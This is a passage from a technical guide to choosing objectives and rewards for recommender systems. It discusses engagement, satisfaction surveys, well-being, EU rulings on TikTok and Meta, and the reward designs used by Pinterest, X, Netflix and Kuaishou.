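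Defenders of engagement can accept all of this and still use engagement as a metric in many products. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and a longer session on an app for learning chess openings is probably a better one. They also suggest that even a little extra user data could help a platform learn which kind of content it has. Their model leaves out content that changes during a session and tastes that change over time. They also assume that the reflective self is right about what the user wants, but someone who has just enjoyed an unplanned evening of films might disagree.

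### What users say they want

The obvious way to get extra data is to ask people. The wording determines which target the team is measuring, so small differences matter. "Did you enjoy this video?" measures satisfaction. "Do you want more videos like this?" is closer to a considered preference, and "Looking back on last week, was your time here well spent?" is closer still. The man with the football clips might answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third.

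Satisfaction surveys improve on clicks because a user can report that a video was a waste of time after watching all of it. But most users ignore surveys, those who respond may differ from the rest, and people who have already quit never see them. A recommender can also earn a high score by changing a user's taste to suit the catalogue, a weakness Dean and Morgenstern identified in ratings. Reflective preferences are more stable but harder to collect, and people may describe the person they would like to be, so a feed full of documentaries would not serve someone who asks for them but never opens one.

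For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran a preregistered audit of Twitter (now X) to test how far engagement and stated preference diverge. They compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a reverse chronological feed and asked users about the posts.

The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this gap between what engagement ranking selects and what users prefer. The result about preferences concerns political posts, though, and engagement ranking may do better with recipes or sport.

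Chronological order is a useful baseline in such a study but a weak target. It favours accounts that post often, even if all their followers find them tedious.

When Milli and colleagues then ranked posts by users' stated preferences, angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but the ranking may also have favoured posts that agreed with the user's existing views. Both effects can come from one rule. Suppose a user gives 5 to a polite post from her own side, 3 to a polite post from the other side, and 1 to a hostile post from either. Sorting by her ratings puts the hostile posts last, but it also puts the other side's polite posts below every polite post from her own.

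Whether that counts as a fault depends on whose interests the target covers. The user got what she asked for, but people who care about how citizens understand one another may object, and so may people attacked in hostile posts. A survey of her preferences won't measure their interests. Milli and colleagues recommend balancing engagement against stated preferences. That seems sensible, but a team still has to choose the weights, and if users both click on and approve of posts they agree with, no weighting of the two signals will bring back the other side's posts.

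The audit compares what each ranking selects, so it cannot show how people would feel or behave after months with a feed ranked by their stated preferences. A team considering that target would need a field experiment.

### Well-being

A well-being target covers effects that users may not connect with the app, such as poor sleep or low mood. To measure it, a team would have to repeatedly survey the same people about their lives over months and compare them with similar people who had a different feed. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. Those experiments tested the effect of using a platform at all, so they are weak evidence about how any particular ranking affects people.

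On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed, in a case about ranking that centres on well-being. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin's (2026) *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.

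If each video is harmless and the damage comes from seeing hundreds of them, a reward based on scores for single videos won't reflect that damage, so the team has to measure sequences of videos.

TikTok has a tool, which it calls dispersion, that is meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem if someone watched them repeatedly. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) finds that TikTok's evidence for the tool doesn't match what the tool does. In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", drawing on figures for videos removed under its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion works on videos that the rules allow, so removal figures don't measure whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme. Isola proposes measuring how often, and for how long, people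 receive recommendations that are harmful because they repeat.

A control group would help answer that, and TikTok has had one. According to Martin, an internal review obtained by Bloomberg showed that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not establish what caused his death, but it shows that a long-running control group, the best way to measure effects on well-being, is hard to defend once a company believes the changes it is withholding protect people.

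Companies may object to well-being as a metric because much of a platform's effect on it depends on the user. TikTok's report attributes part of the risk for adults to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". A more general objection is that people reasonably choose things that make them unhappy. News of a war lowers the mood of almost everyone who watches it, and an agent rewarded for improving mood would learn to hide that news. Well-being therefore probably works better as a guardrail against specific, known harms than as a recommender's only objective.

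### Control over one's own feed

Greene and colleagues' worry about steering leads to a different target, a recommender that its users can direct. Several companies now offer tools for this. Facebook launched one in October 2026 that lets people add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). According to Сизов (2026), in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*, users describe what they want to see in their own words, and their recommendations change in real time. They can also mark a post "interested" or "not interested", and Facebook may ask follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked. Meta, which owns both Facebook and Instagram, first introduced the feature for short videos on Instagram in December 2025 and extended it to the rest of Instagram's feed in June 2026.

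Unlike clicks, such controls let users tell a platform what they want while thinking about the feed as a whole. But offering controls can do very little for users. Isola points out that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by what they change. A team that takes user control seriously would compare how often a theme appears before and after a user asks for less of it, and check again a month later. Martin reports the Commission's finding that, on TikTok, tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

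User controls also face an objection of principle. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* as an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the EU's newest proposal on manipulative design still leaves too much responsibility with users. Controls help people who find them, understand them and have the energy to use them, and those may not be the people a feed harms most. Defenders of controls can reply that a company's judgement of what is good for someone is hardly a safer guide. A platform can accommodate both positions by setting cautious defaults and letting adults change them.

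### When an instruction and later behaviour disagree

Suppose a woman asks an app for fewer diet videos but watches the occasional one it still shows her. An agent rewarded for viewing time will learn from each view to show her more, and after a few weeks her request will have no effect.

Her views are weaker evidence than they appear. Say that 90% of people who give this instruction still mean it a month later. Shown a diet video, those who still mean it watch 30% of the time, on impulse, and those who have changed their minds watch 50% of the time. If a user watches three out of three, the odds that she still means it fall from 9 to 1 to

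$$9 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^3 \approx 1.9 \text{ to } 1$$

which is a probability of about 66%. Only after five out of five does it drop below half, to 41%. This calculation treats her views as independent. If they all come from one bad week, they are weaker evidence still.

So a clear instruction should take priority over later behaviour, which should at most prompt the app to ask whether the instruction still stands. In the example, the app could reasonably ask at the fifth view, using a follow-up question like Facebook's.

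Requests for more of something need a slightly different rule. If a user asks for Spanish lessons and skips every one, he may have changed his mind, or the lessons may be too easy. The app would serve him badly if it kept filling his feed with them. It can reasonably try other lessons, show fewer lessons, and ask him about it. It should not replace them with football clips, because he asked for fewer of those and has not taken that back.

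An instruction can also be out of date. Someone who asked for baby advice three years ago may no longer need it, and may not remember asking. Showing users a dated list of their active instructions deals with most such cases without guessing from their behaviour.

### What the law asks of the objective

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them (Article 27), and requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that works without profiling the user (Article 38), but it does not specify what recommenders should reward. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present recommender options equally, not to nudge people towards profiling, and to honour their choices.

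Articles 34 and 35 go further for the largest platforms. They must assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks, which include risks to minors and to users' well-being, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission has relied on these duties in a series of cases:

- In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok calling them "categorically false".
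- In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that it wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll.
- The November 2026 findings on TikTok's feed are the first in which EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. Martin reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time.

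Preliminary findings are not rulings, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

Two proposals would regulate the objective more directly, although neither is law yet. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, has rules for feeds shown to under-18s. According to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026), Article 10 would give primary weight to preferences that minors state explicitly and, by default, switch off recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals. It would also require metrics for quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. Martin describes a milder rule, a ban on relying solely on engagement signals, so a team planning for the Act should read the text of Article 10. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in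 the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), Article 9 would ban designs likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, even if the company did not intend that effect.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, covers adults too. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the act would let users disable addictive features such as endless scrolling. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that it would also ban every trader with an online interface from using interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

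California's SB 976 requires parental consent before under-18s get personalised feeds. TikTok lost a court challenge to the law in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

### Writing the target down

A team can settle most of these questions in a page or two. It should do so before training an agent, because afterwards it will be strongly tempted to describe whatever the agent improved as the goal.

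1. **State the target as a claim about people that could turn out to be false.** For a short-video app it might read: "Adults who use the app every week say, a month later, that the time was worth it and that they would choose the same mix again." A phrase such as "delight our users" will not do, because no result could contradict it.

2. **Name the people it covers, and the people it leaves out.** This example leaves out minors, people who have quit, the makers of the videos, and anyone whom a video attacks. Each group needs either a guardrail metric or a written admission that nobody is measuring the effect on them. People who quit need particular care, because when unhappy users leave, the average satisfaction of those who remain goes up.

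3. **Decide which evidence wins.** The team might rank an explicit instruction above a month-later judgement, that judgement above a same-day rating, and all three above viewing time. Writing the order down prevents people from picking whichever measure favours their launch.

4. **List the results that would mean the reward is missing the target.** Examples are sessions growing by 5% while the share of users who call their time well spent falls by two points, a theme returning to its old share of the feed a month after a user asked for less of it, or heavy users closing their accounts after months of rising use. The last of these is the "cold turkey" pattern from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which a report on average session length would miss until it was too late.

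5. **Say whose preferences count if the recommender changes them.** A team can record what new users want before the feed has had much influence on them, and use the comparison group described earlier to check for induced preference shift. If it finds any, rising satisfaction may mean only that people have grown used to what the app shows them, and someone with the authority to change the reward should have to decide whether that is acceptable.

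## Turn users' actions and answers into a reward

A written target usually concerns how people feel weeks later, but the agent needs a reward after every recommendation, so a team has to build the reward from what it can observe soon afterward. The team lists the available signals, corrects them for exposure, tests what each one indicates about the target, adds signs that a recommendation went badly, and then combines them. A team that starts by combining signals may spend months tuning the weight of one that rises when the target falls.

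### List the signals

Users deliberately save, share, reply to, hide or report items, and a few answer surveys. They also produce signals such as viewing time without meaning to. For each signal, the team should list the possible causes. A long view may come from interest, confusion or a phone left on a table, and a reply may be thanks or an insult.

A company can start with another company's list of signals, but needs to adapt it to its own users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest chose its signals. Earlier researchers had used time spent and repeat views of the same item as signs of lasting value. These did not transfer directly to Pinterest, where people mostly look at pictures for inspiration, and where saving or downloading a picture is especially informative.

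### Correct for exposure

A user who scrolls past more items has more chances to click, so a raw click count partly measures how many items the app showed. Suppose a user normally sees 50 Pins a day and clicks 5. If she sees 400 one day and clicks 20, her click count quadruples, but her click rate falls from 10% to 5%.

Wang and colleagues compare each day with the user's own recent baseline:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{a}{I} - \tilde{r}$$

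Here $a$ is the number of actions of one kind that day, $I$ is the number of Pins shown, and $\tilde{r}$ is the user's median number of such actions per Pin over the previous two weeks. In the example, $\hat{x} = 20/400 - 5/50 = -0.05$.

Dividing by impressions lowers the score for days of aimless scrolling, but also for days when a user scrolls for longer because the feed is good. It is worth computing each signal with and without the division and finding out why the two results differ.

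### Test each signal against the target

Pinterest's team screened candidate signals by three criteria. A signal had to correlate with users coming back later, not only with their activity at the time. It had to be observable during the session or shortly afterwards. It also had to remain predictive after the analysis controlled for related signals, so that two measures of the same behaviour would not both pass.

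The test used people who had almost stopped using Pinterest. Each example centres on one day for a user who had been active on at most one day in each of the two preceding weeks. The example is positive if the user was then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, as about 4% of these users were. The researchers expanded 174 basic measurements of the day's behaviour into roughly a thousand candidates, then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on hundreds of thousands of examples to tell positive examples from negative ones.

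Given one user who became active and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model is too weak to reveal much about any one person, but it is good enough to separate promising signals from poor ones. The table shows how groups of signals correlated with later activity under two corrections. The percentile correction compares the day's figure with the user's own past figures, so the 20 clicks in the example would score near the top.

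| Signal | By percentile | Per Pin shown, against own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Light engagement with many categories | Positive, strong | Negative, strong |
| Pin clicks | Positive, strong | Negative, medium |
| Exploring related Pins from varied starting points | Positive, medium | Negative, medium |
| Using several parts of the app | Positive, weak | Negative, weak |
| Saves | Positive, medium | Positive, strong |
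| Exploring related Pins | Positive, strong | Positive, strong |
| Deep engagement with many categories | Positive, strong | Positive, medium |

Four signals changed sign once the analysis accounted for exposure. A team that looked only at percentiles would have rewarded clicks and light browsing, but after this adjustment both were associated with less activity later. Variety was a good sign when users explored several subjects in depth, but a bad one when they only glanced at them.

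Wang and colleagues also linked deep actions to more browsing, and longer sessions to earlier return visits. Users who had just opened and saved a Pin on the home feed went on to view an average of 7.80 more feed pages, compared with 4.45 for users who had only arrived there. The median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that these observations do not establish cause. For example, someone planning a wedding will save more, stay longer and come back sooner almost regardless of what Pinterest recommends.

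The screen also selects only for signals that predict its label. Pinterest's label is active days, so a signal that passes predicts engagement. A team that wants people to say a month later that the time was worth it could run the same screen with those answers as the label, though it would have far fewer examples.

### Reward what a recommendation leads to

Pinterest used the signals that passed to build what Wang and colleagues call downstream rewards, which credit a recommendation with what the user does afterwards. When a user opens a Pin, which Pinterest calls a closeup, the app offers related Pins, and the user may move from one to the next. The reward for a deeper session adds up the valuable actions along the way:

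$$R^{\text{eng}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

where $n$ is the number of later events in the session and $r_i$ is the value of the action at step $i$. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values, and other actions have a value of zero. As in the return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose a save is worth 1, a download is worth 2 and $\gamma = 0.9$. A user opens a recommended Pin, opens a related one, saves the next, opens another and downloads the one after that. The original Pin's reward is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.9^3 \times 2 = 2.358$, even though the user neither saved nor downloaded it and a reward for immediate saves would have been 0.

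Another reward encourages users to find new uses for the app. It is 1 if the user engages with a Pin unlike all their established interests, and 0 otherwise. To measure likeness, Pinterest represents Pins and interests as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. A Pin counts as new if its cosine with every established interest is below 0.6. Requiring novelty keeps the reward from favouring Pins like those the user already engages with, and requiring engagement as well keeps it from favouring random Pins.

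These rewards work with reinforcement learning, but Pinterest used supervised learning, which it found easier to deploy, to train its ranking models to predict or emphasise them. In live tests on the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised successful sessions by 0.36%. Rewarding new uses raised successful sessions by 0.1% and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more use cases by 0.18%.

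The gains in successful sessions follow partly from the definition of a successful session, which counts saves and downloads. The 0.1% rise in weekly active users after the deeper-session reward launched is better evidence, because users have to come back to be counted.

Pinterest's first version stored precomputed rewards in a table, so changing a formula meant recomputing the table and all the training data that depended on it. The team now stores each user's sequence of actions and computes rewards during training. This cut the time between an idea and an experiment from about three weeks to two days, which matters because the first definition of a reward is often wrong.

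### Add negative signals

If a reward counts only positive actions, an item that users ignore and an item that annoys them both earn zero. A post that 3 people in 100 like and 20 hate then earns more than one that 2 like and nobody dislikes.

Explicit complaints are rare, so Pinterest looked for a more common sign of disappointment and found the shallow closeup, when a user opens a Pin and leaves it almost at once. Closeups shorter than a second were much less likely than longer ones to lead to a save or further exploration, and more likely to end the session. These short closeups were about as common as saves.

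Wang and colleagues count a closeup as shallow if it lasts less than a threshold $\delta$ and no valuable action follows it in the same session. The penalty is

$$R^{\text{neg}} = -\lambda \times (\text{number of shallow closeups})$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the live system, the ranking model predicts the probability of a shallow closeup for each Pin, and the final score falls as that probability rises.

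The threshold was difficult to choose. In offline analysis, very short thresholds produced too few examples, and long ones included too many harmless closeups. The team launched with one second for everyone, and the home feed's overall metrics improved. Over a longer period, however, retention and engagement trended down among less active users, whom Pinterest calls non-core. Users also moved from the home feed to related Pins more often but engaged less in other parts of the app.

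The explanation was that people look at different speeds. The chance that a closeup leads to a valuable action rises sharply at around one second for core users and at around half a second for others. A less active user who looked at a Pin for 0.7 seconds may well have been interested, but the single threshold could count that look as a rejection and push similar Pins down.

For the second launch, Pinterest set the threshold at 1 second for core users and 0.5 seconds for everyone else. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, unsuccessful ones fell by 0.40%, and users hid and reported fewer Pins. Daily and weekly use trended upwards in both groups. The team had also retuned the strength of the penalty, so the new thresholds may not explain all of the improvement. Still, behaviour changed at points half a second apart in the two groups, which is a good reason not to copy a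 threshold from one group or page to another. Pinterest uses 2 seconds on the page of related Pins, where people look for longer.

### Extend survey answers to everyone

Surveys can come closer to the target than any of these actions, but a platform may get only one answer for every several thousand views. The usual solution is to train a model on the views that have answers. The model predicts the answer from data the platform has for every view, such as the topic, the viewing time and whether the user saved the item. Its prediction then serves as the reward for views without an answer.

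The model can repeat a bias in who answers. Recall that 40% of those who click video A are satisfied, against 80% for video B. Suppose that 10% of satisfied viewers answer the survey, but only 4% of dissatisfied ones do. The answers then put A's satisfaction at

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.10}{0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.04} = 62.5\%$$

and B's at 90.9%. Multiplying by the click rates gives estimated satisfied clicks of 0.188 for A and 0.182 for B, so A wins, although the true figures are 0.12 and 0.16. A larger survey with the same response rates would give the same wrong ranking more precisely.

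A different error occurs when the model lacks the information to distinguish clicks on A from clicks on B, even if everyone answers. Its best prediction for both is then the average satisfaction across all clicks, which is 56% if the videos had equal exposure. Each video's estimated reward is 0.56 times its click rate. This ranks the videos exactly as click rate does, so the agent would optimise for clicks while the team believed it was optimising for satisfaction.

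The agent also learns to exploit the model's mistakes, as it did with the accidental taps. Suppose a thousand videos each satisfy 60% of viewers, and the model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The agent will recommend the video with the highest prediction, which will be overrated by about 16 points on average.

A team can reduce these errors by surveying a random sample of views, following up with some of the people who did not answer, and checking predictions separately for each topic and type of user. It also needs new survey answers after every change of policy, because the new policy will recommend items that the old answers barely covered.

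### Combine the signals with weights

The most common way to combine signals is a weighted sum. In the two-video example, give a click a weight of 1 and a satisfied click an additional weight of $w$. The expected rewards are

$$R_A = 0.30 + 0.12\,w \qquad\qquad R_B = 0.20 + 0.16\,w$$

and B overtakes A when $w$ exceeds 2.5. Showing B to 100 users instead of A loses 10 clicks and gains 4 satisfied ones, so the team has to value each extra satisfied click at more than 2.5 ordinary clicks. A team that finds it hard to choose $w$ can ask that question directly: how many clicks would it give up for one more satisfied user?

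Milli, Pierson and Garg treat the choice of weights as a balance between value, noise and strategic behaviour. An action or answer deserves more weight if it reliably shows that users value an item, a model can predict it accurately, and creators find it hard to manufacture. Satisfaction answers tend to be reliable signs of value but hard to predict accurately, while clicks are easy to predict but also easy for creators to bait. Noise can greatly reduce the weight an action or answer deserves. If two unbiased predictions of the same quantity have independent errors, and one has twice the standard error of the other, the most precise weighted average gives the noisier prediction a quarter of the other's weight.

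### X's published weights

X publishes more of its ranking formula than most platforms do. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 and that Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks. X says a post's final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Choosing the weights requires the same judgement as choosing a reward, although this ranking step is not itself reinforcement learning.

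On 13 August, X added the weights it uses in production. These are some of the values that Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
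| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Social Media Today gives the same negative weights in rounded form. Many readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them in a note added the next day, explaining that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will take the action, not a count of what others have done. According to X, a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report. The average penalty for reports is therefore less than half the average credit for likes, because $234/1000$ is less than half of 0.5. But if a viewer has a one in a thousand chance of reporting a given post, the penalty is 0.234, and offsetting it would take another 47 percentage points of like probability.

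Antipov also says that X uses a rejection for ranking only if the post appeared in that user's home feed. People who share a link in a chat and report the post together should therefore have much less effect on its reach.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a change in one weight can mislead when read alone. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Mick analyzes the code from after 24 November and finds that the weight on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72 since August. Over the same period, the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty had shrunk from 86 times a like to 79 times, though it had grown relative to a copied link, which was still worth 20.

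Heavy weights also attract manipulation. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback but warned that people could use the published formula to game the ranking. By August 2026, a reply was worth five reposts. In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably active but could not confirm it because one switch is missing from the public code.

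In October 2026 Musk announced that X was improving its predictions of how long users view a post and whether they read it to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not explained the rollout or how much the new predictions would count relative to the existing signals. A better prediction affects the feed only through its weight in the ranking formula. In the code that Mick analysed, likes still counted, and a prediction of whether users would finish a video had a weight of zero.

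Finishing a post may be better evidence of interest than clicking on it, but people finish short posts more easily than long ones. If X compares posts of different lengths without correcting for length, it will favour short ones.

*Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, asks platforms to disclose both their weights and the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users. X's release provides the weights. To judge whether −43.2 is a good weight, an outsider would also need the metrics, because the right weight depends on the outcome it is meant to improve.

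### Learn the weights, or weight the training data

Most teams used to set the weights in a combined score by hand and adjust them after live experiments. ShareChat instead searched for the weights that made the score correlate best with retention, then tuned them by experiment. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) replaced this method with a learner that treats the whole set of weights as its action and a north-star metric as its reward.

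Jeunen and colleagues randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks, recorded what those users did, and looked for the weights with the best cautious estimate of the outcome. They recommend drawing the weights from a bell-shaped distribution rather than a uniform one, because it puts more draws near the weights already in use. If a team draws each of eight weights uniformly from a range around its current value, only about 17% of draws keep all eight within the middle 80% of their ranges ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$), so most of the data come from unusual combinations.

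Retention was too noisy to learn from. The estimates for the new weights were so uncertain that they included a rise of up to 300%, which no change of ranking could plausibly produce. The team therefore used a more sensitive reward, a combination of metrics fitted to past A/B tests to detect changes in the north-star metric. The resulting weights improved this reward in a live test with 6.4 million users. In a similar test on a second platform, there were also significant gains in retention and time spent. Learning the weights saves a lot of manual tuning, but the team still has to choose the north-star metric, and a learner that maximises retention will find weights that are good only for retention.

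Netflix applies its rewards at a different point. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a ranker built on a language model, which reads a member's history as text and scores the whole catalogue. Separate reward models judge each past engagement, giving higher values to those that tend to bring members back, lead them to explore more of the catalogue or sustain their viewing. Other rewards rebalance films, games, live events and podcasts, or new titles and old ones, to meet business goals. Netflix combines all of these into one weight per training example, which multiplies that example's contribution to the ranking loss:

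$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n} w_n \log p(i_n \mid x_n)$$

where $i_n$ is the title the member chose, $x_n$ is the member's history and context, and $w_n$ is the weight.

Suppose 60 of 100 similar members played another episode of a familiar series, and the other 40 tried a film that led them to explore further. Without weights, the best model gives the episode a probability of 60% and the film 40%. If each episode play has a weight of 0.5 and each film play a weight of 1.5, the totals become 30 and 60, and the probabilities become 33% and 67%.

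The model's probabilities are therefore proportional to reward times past frequency, like those of the uncorrected learner in the YouTube simulation, so this method also needs a correction for exposure.

Li and colleagues chose this loss because it is simple, stable and computationally efficient. In preliminary experiments, reinforcement-learning methods did better than plain supervised training but needed much more computation. GenRec raised Netflix's core online metric by 0.006% in a four-week test, a small but statistically significant gain. The test compared the entire new system with the old one, so it does not show how much the reward weights contributed. Because one weight mixes member satisfaction with business goals, a team using this method should also record the components separately. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether the ranker promotes games because members value them or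 because the company wants them played.

### Use a constraint when there is a floor

A weighted sum allows any loss in one quantity if the gain in another is large enough. Constrained optimisation instead maximises one quantity while keeping another at or above a set minimum. In the two-video example, the team might maximise clicks while requiring at least 0.15 satisfied clicks per user.

If the app shows B to a share $x$ of users and A to the rest, it gets $0.30 - 0.10x$ clicks and $0.12 + 0.04x$ satisfied clicks per user. The floor requires $x = 0.75$, which gives 0.225 clicks per user. A weighted sum is a poor way to reach this mix because the agent shows everyone A when $w$ is below 2.5 and everyone B when it is above. At exactly 2.5, all mixtures score the same. A constrained learner can raise $w$ whenever satisfaction is below the floor and lower it whenever satisfaction is above. The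 weight then settles near 2.5, which is the number of clicks the app gives up for each additional satisfied click.

The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou developed a constrained method of this general kind for its recommender. It is an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses videos and another estimates the long-run reward. Watch time is the main goal, and responses such as likes, follows and shares are secondary ones. The method first trains a separate policy for each secondary response, then trains a final policy to increase watch time while staying close to the others. This avoids having to decide how many minutes of viewing a follow is worth, but staying close to a policy that earns follows is a weaker guarantee than requiring a minimum number of them.

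Weights suit goals that a team is willing to trade against each other, such as saves and shares, and they reward improvement at every level. A constraint suits a limit that the team would not knowingly cross for any amount of engagement, such as a maximum rate of repeated self-harm content. It does not reward doing better than the limit. The team must be able to measure the limited quantity well, and the limit must be achievable. If the team demanded 0.17 satisfied clicks per user, no mix of A and B could reach that level, and the learner would raise $w$ forever.

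Many real systems combine a weighted sum with a constraint. Pinterest's score is a weighted sum, but the team constrains its choice of weights to those that improve retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. A constraint protects only the average it applies to. Pinterest's first penalty improved the home feed's overall metrics while less active users drifted away, so a floor on those metrics would not have blocked it. A separate floor for less active users, measured for long enough, could have.

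## Set the time horizon and deal with late outcomes

Pinterest's first penalty initially improved the home feed, but less active users later began to gradually leave, so a team also has to decide how long a period the reward should cover. An immediate reward counts only the response to the item just shown. A session-level return adds up the rewards until the user leaves, and a long-run reward covers the following weeks or months.

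### How the discount factor picks a winner

Return to the app that shows one video a day, where A has the higher click rate (0.30 against 0.20) and B the higher return rate (0.7 against 0.5). Suppose that anyone who misses a day is lost for good. If the app always shows the same video, the expected discounted clicks from a user who is there today are

$$V = c + \gamma p V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{c}{1-\gamma p}$$

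where $c$ is the click rate, $p$ is the return rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $c$ is today's click, and $\gamma p V$ is everything that follows if the user returns.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.541 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

B overtakes A once $\gamma$ passes 10/11, or about 0.91. Without discounting, the result depends on how many days the team counts. A has more total clicks over any period of up to six days, and B has more over seven days or longer. A five-day experiment would therefore favour A, even if the team cared about the whole year.

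B's advantage also depends on lapsed users staying away. If they have more than a 10% chance of returning on any given day, A earns more clicks per day even in the very long run, because the app soon recovers the users it drives away. This return rate is worth measuring before debating $\gamma$.

A discount factor means little until the team defines a step. The weights on successive rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans roughly ten steps ahead. Ten steps last about half an hour in a music stream where each step is a track, and ten days in an app with one step a day. Maystre and colleagues point out that two earlier recommenders used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 with one recommendation per step, so both planned over only a short sequence of recommendations.

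In Maystre and colleagues' model, $\gamma$ is the probability that a user keeps the account for another day. A service that loses 2% of its subscribers a month would set $\gamma$ at about 0.9993 a day. This $\gamma$ covers only departures that recommendations cannot affect. Departures that recommendations cause have to enter the calculation separately, through a term such as the return rate $p$ above, or the agent gets no credit for preventing them.

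### What a longer horizon costs

An immediate reward arrives within seconds and measures the response to one recommendation. A session return arrives within hours but combines the effects of every item in the session. With a 60-day reward, a podcast released today will have no complete outcomes for two months.

Later outcomes are noisier. Suppose a better recommendation raises the chance that a user plays a show from 5% to 5.5%. An experiment needs about 31,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level. If the same recommendation adds one minute to the user's total listening over two months, and that total has a standard deviation of 600 minutes across users, detecting the extra minute takes about 5.6 million users per group.

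Credit is also harder to assign. If someone still listens to a podcast after two months, the reason might be the recommendation that introduced it, later reminders, or a playlist the person heard before finding it. Maystre and colleagues add that the value of the first recommendation depends on later ones, since a new show may be worth suggesting only if the app will bring it up again. At Spotify, separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each optimises its own immediate results, so they must coordinate to pursue a long-run goal.

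### Spotify's podcast experiments

Spotify's system from 2023 avoided much of this difficulty by modelling each user's habit with each show separately. Maystre and colleagues scored each unfamiliar show as

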